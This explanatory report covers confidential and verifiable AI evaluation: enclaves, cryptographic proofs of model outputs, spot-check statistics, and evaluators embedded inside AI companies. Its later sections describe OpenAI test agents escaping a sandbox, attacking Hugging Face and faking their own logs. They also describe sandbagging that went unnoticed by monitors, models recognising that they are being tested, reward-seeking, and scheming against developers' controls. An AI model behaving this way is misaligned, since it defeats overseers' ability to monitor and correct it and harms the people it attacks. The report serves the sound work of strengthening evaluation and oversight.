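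Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that in August 2026, MLCommons and Google Cloud began offering enclaves through MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI. Developers can have a model tested on real patient data without showing the hospital their code or seeing the records. These tests combine the two problems in this field, because the hidden test set contains information that could harm patients if it leaked.

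In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the counterpart of UK AISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will use PySyft and later software to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, for example for national security. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards, including ways to measure how AI affects workers' productivity. The announcement does not name any AI company that will submit a model.

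A government institute could bring classified questions to such a test, but it would still need the provider's consent, even though an enclave can remove the provider's argument that outside testing would expose its model. Beers and Toner note that in all of OpenMined's trials up to then, the system's owner could refuse any question. They suggest laws that would require companies to allow important research.

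## Can multiparty computation and zero-knowledge proofs handle large language models?

An evaluator that doesn't want to rely on a chip maker can use the cryptographic methods from fairness audits. In 2026 it became practical to prove that a particular language model produced a particular answer, but the provider has to see the questions to do so. Multiparty computation (MPC) can hide the questions as well as the model, though available measurements suggest it is practical only for very short answers.

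### Why language models cost so much more

A language model with 7 billion weights does about 7 billion multiplications for every token it reads or writes, and a 500-word answer has roughly 670 tokens. By comparison, counting the lender's approvals in group B took 1,000 multiplications.

Ordinary AI chips are fast because they multiply numbers of only 8 or 16 bits. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that proofs instead use whole numbers modulo a prime. In some systems these are about 256 bits long, so one multiplication takes many smaller ones. Even so, other steps add more overhead, because multiplications can be handled in bulk. A protocol called sumcheck lets a provider prove a sum of a billion products in 30 rounds, each halving the number of terms. In MPC, the parties can mask a whole table of weights at once.

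Steps that are neither sums nor products cause more trouble. One of them is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

softmax(sᵢ) = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which the model uses to weight earlier tokens. Normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, is also awkward because it needs square roots and division. Zero-knowledge proofs usually handle these functions with a public table that lists every permitted input with its output, and the provider proves that each pair it used is in the table. In MPC, the parties have to build the functions from additions, multiplications and comparisons on secret shares, and exchange messages at each stage.

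Long texts make this worse because softmax compares each token with all earlier ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts 108 billion table lookups for a text of 4,096 tokens and 720 billion for a text four times as long. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for four models with one to two billion parameters, even though the texts were only 512 tokens long.

The provider also has to convert the model's fractions to whole numbers that never wrap around. Solberg's system works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 537 million, which fits. If a larger sum wrapped around, a provider could prove a false result, so the proof has to limit the size of every intermediate value.

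Conversion changes the model slightly. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and one different token can change the rest of an answer. The model's abilities change less. Converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on the MMLU exam. The provider still has to run the converted version during the evaluation, and the proof does not cover the original.

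### What a proof costs now

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Anthropic published a much faster system, FlashProve, in November 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the goal as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of the model used to test FlashProve took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, compared with about nine seconds for FlashProve.

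Proving a finished answer is easier than producing it, because the model writes one token at a time but can process the finished text in a single pass. Xia and colleagues note that recent systems use this to prove a whole answer at once.

| | zkLLM (2024) | FlashProve (2026) | Sable (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 13 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion |
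| Hardware | one A100 GPU | one H100 GPU, about 290 GB of ordinary memory | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU, about 108 GB of ordinary memory |
| Tokens proved per second | 2.6 | 110 | 44 |
| Size of proof | under 0.2 MB for 2,048 tokens | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | yes | yes | no |
| Time for 1,000 answers | 4.6 days | 2.6 hours | 6.4 hours |

The FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The last row is an estimate for a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 500-word answers. It allows 670 tokens for each answer and about 350 for the question, which just fits into FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens. The total is 1,024,000 tokens, and

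1,024,000 / 110 ≈ 9,300 seconds, or 2.6 hours

for FlashProve on one GPU. The estimates for the other two systems assume that several short answers can share one proof at the same speed per token. The 1,000 FlashProve proofs would take up 18.8 GB. Checking one takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so a machine with 24 threads could check them all in about 15 minutes if it has enough memory.

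Sable's proofs would cost about $16 at the GPU price Solberg uses. Proofs for models that reason at length before answering would cost more. With 16,384 tokens per question, the benchmark would take Sable about 110 hours on one GPU and cost $280, which is still little compared with paying experts to write the questions.

These estimates don't account for what each proof covers. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the most likely next token after the text in the window. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but with a looser test that doesn't require each token to be the model's top choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as if it were complete. Sable covers every token, the sampling and where the reply ends.

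However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 such proofs, or roughly 80 benchmarks of this size, would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, and a provider with secret weights would need something like FlashProve. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's designers verified its security guarantees with the proof assistant Lean, but do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

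### Hiding the questions as well

A FlashProve proof shows the evaluator that the answers came from the committed model, but it does not stop the questions from leaking. Leaks are common even when nobody intends them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have exposed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through ordinary use. The survey put the total at 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks.

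TRUCE is a platform for testing models on private benchmarks. Its users can choose between several arrangements, including a trusted third party that receives both the model and the questions, an enclave, and MPC between the two owners. Rajore and colleagues compared these three using Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and a test with 5,153 items in which the model predicts the last word of a passage:

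| | Time per item | Traffic for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.053 seconds | 26 GB |
| Enclave | 0.054 seconds | 26 GB |
| MPC | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 GB |

Running the test with MPC was about 230 times slower than having the third party run it. The two machines exchanged 38.6 GB for each item, which takes 6 to 13 seconds on their 24-gigabit link, depending on how evenly traffic is split between the two directions. Much of the time was therefore spent moving data, and the test would be far slower over an ordinary internet connection. The protocol assumes that both parties follow the rules and know the model's architecture, which many providers would refuse to disclose.

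These figures are tolerable for multiple-choice questions of about 100 tokens, where the model only has to output a letter. A thousand questions would take 3.4 hours and 39 terabytes of traffic.

Free-text answers are another matter, because the shortcut for proofs doesn't work here. The parties have to produce each token in secret before they can start on the next one. If every token cost a hundredth of a 100-token pass, the benchmark of 1,000 questions would take

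1,024,000 × 0.123 seconds ≈ 35 hours

and 395 terabytes of traffic. This is optimistic, since a token on its own takes almost as many rounds of messages as 100 tokens together. If each of the 670,000 answer tokens took as long as a full pass, the run would last 95 days and move 26,000 terabytes. Both estimates are for a model much smaller than today's best. They also rest on measurements from 2024, and Rajore and colleagues expected the traffic to keep falling.

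### Proofs and hashes for published benchmarks

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed using zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check later, to verify developers' own benchmark scores. Outsiders otherwise have to take these scores on trust. The developer runs its committed model on a dataset, proves the outputs and packages the proofs into a certificate of the score. This would expose a made-up score but not a model that had trained on the test, so here too the developer should commit to its model before it receives fresh questions. zkLLMPoT also lets the auditor choose the test material, and it proves how well a committed model does on that material. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts of the calculation it covers took 131 seconds for 512 tokens.

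ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, extends the proof to the training data. The provider commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. It can then provably answer questions about either, such as whether a certain text was in the training data. An evaluator could use this to look for leaked test questions. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on image classifiers and recommendation systems, and training a frontier model takes vastly more computation. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of light fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

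In Paul Bricman's 2023 proposal, hashmarks, the evaluator publishes the questions in readable form but only hashes of the correct answers, so someone who downloads a benchmark about weapons doesn't get an answer key. A developer hashes its model's answer and checks whether the result matches, which requires no proofs.

Hashmarks can't hide the answers to multiple-choice questions, because anyone can hash all four options. If a question has a million plausible short answers and the hash function is slow enough to take a second, trying them all takes about 12 days on one processor. A capable model could make the list much shorter. Answers also have to match exactly, because "5 ml" and "5 millilitres" have different hashes. Hashmarks therefore cannot score a page of laboratory advice. The questions are also public, so a provider can train its model to refuse them.

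### Paying for fewer proofs

A provider does not have to prove every answer. It can commit to its model and send all 1,000 answers, after which the evaluator picks some at random and demands proofs for those. If the provider has replaced a share s of the answers with text from another model, the chance that k checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k

| Share of answers replaced | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance | Time for the 95% checks with FlashProve |
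|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 47 seconds |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 4.5 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 9 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 46 minutes |

(Slightly fewer checks are enough in practice, because the evaluator never picks the same answer twice.)

For a benchmark that yields a single percentage, a few dozen proofs are nearly as good as a thousand. To reduce a dangerous model's score from 60% to 50%, the provider has to spoil at least 100 of the 1,000 answers, and 29 checks would probably expose that. Spoiling ten answers is much harder to detect but lowers the score by only one point. A few dozen proofs are not enough if one successful answer would be alarming in itself, because the provider then needs to hide only that answer.

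*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies random checks within a single answer. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation and proves only randomly chosen pieces. Each check allows for rounding errors, so the provider can run its ordinary model without converting it to whole numbers. If half the computation is false, 20 checks miss it about once in a million times. Song's main version needs 315 checks because the provider derives the choice of pieces from a hash and could retry until it gets a favorable selection. Fewer checks are needed if the evaluator chooses the pieces.

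By default, though, this system tolerates false computation or substituted words up to just under half of the total. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much work. Song aims to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, which affects most of the computation. A provider that wants its model to seem harmless has to change much less, perhaps one temperature in a laboratory protocol. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should prefer complete proofs of a few answers to partial proofs of many.

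Partial checks can also reveal parts of the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to its computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals randomly chosen paths through it, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of the same 7-billion-parameter model. But each revealed path includes the weights along it, so the provider of a closed model would disclose a little more of the model with every check.

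Proving only the scoring also reduces the work. An evaluator can commit to its answer key before the test and later prove that the model got 600 of 1,000 questions right, without publishing any questions. This takes little more work than the lender's count of approvals, but it doesn't show where the answers came from, so it needs the random checks as well. If a second language model does the grading, somebody has to prove its work too. With an open 32-billion-parameter grader and up to 4,096 tokens per answer, Sable could do this for at most $64. But those proofs are not zero-knowledge, so whoever checks them also learns something about the questions and answers.

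The evaluator could also encrypt only the questions, because the provider already knows its own weights. With additive homomorphic encryption, the provider could do most of the model's multiplications on the encrypted numbers. *Maverick* (2026) relies on delegating such multiplications to make the use of language models private and verifiable. Softmax is again the difficulty, because the provider can't compute it on numbers encrypted this way. If the provider sent them back for the evaluator to decrypt, the evaluator would see the model's internal values. With 4,096 sufficiently different examples, the evaluator could then solve for all the weights in a layer with 4,096 inputs, much as the bank's developers could solve for group labels. Protecting both sides therefore requires MPC or fully homomorphic encryption for these steps. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference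 of LLMs* (2026) argues that any method of running a model privately can also provide some verification of its answers with little extra computation.

### If proofs were free

Even if a proof took no time or computing power, it would show only that a particular model gave certain answers and that a certain rule turned them into a score, not that the questions measure how dangerous the model is. A model might answer 90% of a biology exam correctly and still be no help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying, while another might do badly on the exam but be good at working out what went wrong. Uplift studies with real people are needed to find out which abilities matter.

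A proof also doesn't show that a grader judged free text well. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 answers would work in a laboratory. If the grading model approves 80% of these and 10% of the other 800, it reports 160 + 80 = 240 working answers. The provider and the evaluator could prove every step of this calculation, and the total would still be too high by 40. The evaluator could correct it as an auditor corrects for a classifier's mistakes, but would need to know the grader's error rates. To measure them, experts have to read a sample of the answers and decide which ones would work.

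## What do evaluators miss if they may not look for themselves?

An expert who reads a sample of answers to check the grading may notice something nobody had thought to test for. The designs described so far leave little room for this, because evaluators must choose their question in advance, and they often find the right one only by reading what a model did.

Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks in a sealed test, and the evaluator learns only the score. If the evaluator could read the transcripts of everything the model wrote and did, it might find that a broken tool caused 20 of the 60 failures. On the other 80 tasks, the model succeeded half the time. The guide *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends checking transcripts for such spurious failures and fixing them. Transcripts can also show sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Much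 of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS.

Evaluators miss less under some sealed designs than under others. In the double-blind test of Gemini, AVERI's staff could read every response to their prompts. But the other side must approve each change to a test. The 2024 pilot took 28 minutes. At that pace, an evaluator who revised a test 50 times would need about 23 hours of joint meetings.

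### A clean result that did not last

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated evaluations found no severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, a model that tended to pursue reward for its own sake. But in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the same model showed a strong propensity to take part.

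A zero-knowledge proof of the first result would have been valid, because the automated tests found nothing severe. The verdict changed because somebody added a scenario based on a real attack, which nobody could have included before the attack happened.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. They found that the agents had learned to fake parts of their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the commands shown no longer matched what the agent had done. They also estimated that around 10% of the agents' activity was missing. A program could have provably counted the forbidden commands in these transcripts correctly and still miscounted the ones the agents had run.

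Evaluators who may read the records themselves can still have too many to read. The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. At ten seconds per entry, one person would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to read just the entries. The team therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run.

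### How much confidence does deeper access support?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's responses. A model that fails a biology test may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it, and its answers can look the same in both cases. An evaluator who can give the model extra training, or examine its internal activations as it answers, has a better chance of telling which.

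In their January 2026 paper on levels of access, Charnock and colleagues connect this argument to two kinds of error. Evaluators may miss a dangerous ability, or they may overstate one, for example because they had no time to repeat a faulty test. Deeper access helps with the first error, and more time and background information help with both.

An enclave could meet part of Casper's demand, since a program inside it can read a model's internal values without showing them to anyone. But it can't examine the company developing the model, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release.

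Testing only the finished model may also miss behaviour that was visible earlier. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. During one stage of training of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who sees only the final score can't tell whether this happened. Reading the model's reasoning is not a complete remedy, because OpenAI found that its Astra model, when told to underperform, could do so without alerting even monitors designed to catch it.

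Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit supports:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | the best of current practice, recommended for frontier AI generally |
| 2 | more about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | a near-term goal for the leading companies |
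| 3 | more again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | not yet feasible |
| 4 | that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | not yet feasible |

The levels depend on how much an auditor has to take on trust, so seeing more documents does not necessarily raise the level. If the company chose all the documents, the auditor still relies on the company.

### Outsiders inside the company

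In September 2026, several heads of AI companies backed a different arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as its staff. Charnock and Williams's team calls this an embedded assessment.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was unilaterally committing to give evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which is a much weaker promise.

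Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they could come to little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in the company's decisions. Its proposed design starts from the company's safety claims, which the evaluators then try to verify or refute. The focus is on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a company should be able to make:

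1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about doing so, somebody would notice.

Actual experience is still limited:

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | March 2026 | July and August 2026 | announced in November 2026 |
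| Staff and time | one person for three weeks | a small team for six days | six people for four months |
| Subject | part of the system that monitors internal AI agents | the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | the four claims above |
| Important limit | narrow scope | no chance to query the model or reach infrastructure data directly | restrictions on publishing what staff say |

The first two took place before the September pledges. METR's evaluator found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the company did not know about, and METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's systems. The team had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but it asked how the company had put the data together, requested a fuller set of transcripts and returned for two more visits.

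Apollo's assessment is part of a first group of agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, which is less than an employee would get.

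### Keeping secrets without cryptography

An embedded evaluator resembles the trusted third party in a fairness audit. The third party receives a copy of the group labels, but the evaluator inspects sensitive information inside the company and leaves most of it there, which is an improvement. Evaluators still remember what they saw, so the company has to rely on contracts, vetting and supervision.

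Other industries have long let outsiders inspect confidential material under restrictions. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms at the bank under inspection and can read the relevant systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts may have to read the other side's source code on that side's computers, with no copies leaving the room. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar measures for AI companies in their paper on embedded assessments, such as company-owned laptops, activity logs, checks on material leaving the building and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They argue that with strict enough rules, an evaluator could be less likely than an employee to carry secrets to a rival, because employees may be free to move straight to one.

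Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, propose a way to match precautions to the access an evaluator needs. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to rate six types of access, from sending prompts to using the company's computing infrastructure, against seven security risks. The risks include model theft, tampering, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended. For each risk, they suggest technical, procedural or contractual controls and specify whether the company, the evaluator or both should apply them.

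The severity ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies of leaks. They are still useful in a negotiation, because a company worried about theft can offer a time limit or a narrower permission when it might otherwise refuse access. RUSI also wants common terms for levels of access, shared security standards and regular revision as threats change.

### Who decides what the public learns?

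The company chooses its evaluators and can decline to invite them back. One commenter on the forum post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* thinks evaluators' fear of losing access if they speak out is a better criticism than the movement of staff between companies and evaluators. Evaluators who work closely with a company's staff for months may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter proposing safeguards against this. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to host several evaluation organisations, protect them from retaliation and give them the same access as highly privileged staff. It also asks evaluators to keep editorial control, publish their methods and terms, and have no other significant business with the company.

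Goodfire's work at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate improving a company's models from judging them. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Both roles are useful, but an evaluator that helps improve a model has a stake in how that model is judged.

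Confidentiality terms can also limit what an evaluator may publish. Under the agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was trivial or alarming. The paper calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement.

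If the company owns the laptop and logs the activity on it, it can also see every test the evaluator runs. This matters little for a question invented on the spot and used once, but it could ruin a benchmark meant for many models. Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers often aim for better results on known evaluations even when the questions have not entered the training data. An embedded evaluator should therefore not bring the questions it is keeping in reserve.

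Other researchers may be unable to repeat the work, because they lack the access and the company may have changed its systems by the time the report appears. Hosting several evaluators helps, especially if they can publish their disagreements. Charnock and Williams's team recommends a continuous presence and detailed reports at least quarterly. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold.

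The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a problem that remains even with good terms. Random checks work for transcripts as they do for proofs. An evaluator who reads 299 transcripts chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding a behaviour that occurs in 1% of all transcripts, provided they recognise it. If the company picks the 299, the calculation no longer applies, however sensitive the documents are.

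Exploration can also lead evaluators to see differences that aren't real. If an evaluator compares two versions of a model on 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An evaluator who reports only the most striking difference may therefore be reporting noise.

### Explore first, then seal the test

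Both problems call for a second test on fresh material, and the sealed designs are good at providing one. Suppose that Apollo's staff, while reading transcripts, notice that a model sometimes switches off a log that slows it down. The company retrains the model and says that it now does this in fewer than 1% of such tasks. The parties could check the claim as follows:

1. They write down exactly what counts as switching off a log and which tasks the claim covers.
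2. The company commits to the retrained model.
3. Colleagues of the evaluators, working outside the company, write new tasks that the company has not seen.
4. An enclave runs the committed model on these tasks and reports how often it switched off the log.
5. If the result is surprising, the evaluators inside the company investigate, and their colleagues write new tasks for the next test.

If the model leaves the log alone in all 299 tasks, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate at which it touches the log is below 1%. The test is strict, because a model that touches the log in only 0.5% of tasks would still fail it 78% of the time. A larger test could allow a few slips. The result applies only to tasks like those tested, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual.

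This order keeps the reserve tasks secret while still letting people look around beforehand. It also gives the company something it can publish without revealing the transcripts that raised the concern. The evaluators still have to make sure that the definition in step 1 captures what worried them, because a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it (Anthropic, *Building strong safety evaluations*, 2026).

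Some claims need no exploration, such as a score on a secret exam or the identity of the model that produced an answer. Others, such as whether managers would delay a release after a warning, depend on interviews and records. Apollo's four claims need both approaches:

| Claim | For people inside the company | For a sealed test |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | read the training tasks and consider what a model would learn from them | search all the tasks for a flaw that someone has already described |
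| Strong tests found no tendency to subvert | invent new scenarios | run unseen scenarios on the committed model |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | find out what the company did not record | search every record for known signs |
| Somebody would notice subversive reasoning | look for new ways to conceal it | plant known examples and count how many the monitors catch |

The third claim is the hardest to establish because it contains the word "never". If a company has a million records and a random sample of 299 contains nothing suspicious, nearly 10,000 of the records could still be bad. A program could search all million without showing them to anyone, but it would find only the signs it was programmed to look for, and the agents might have faked the records.
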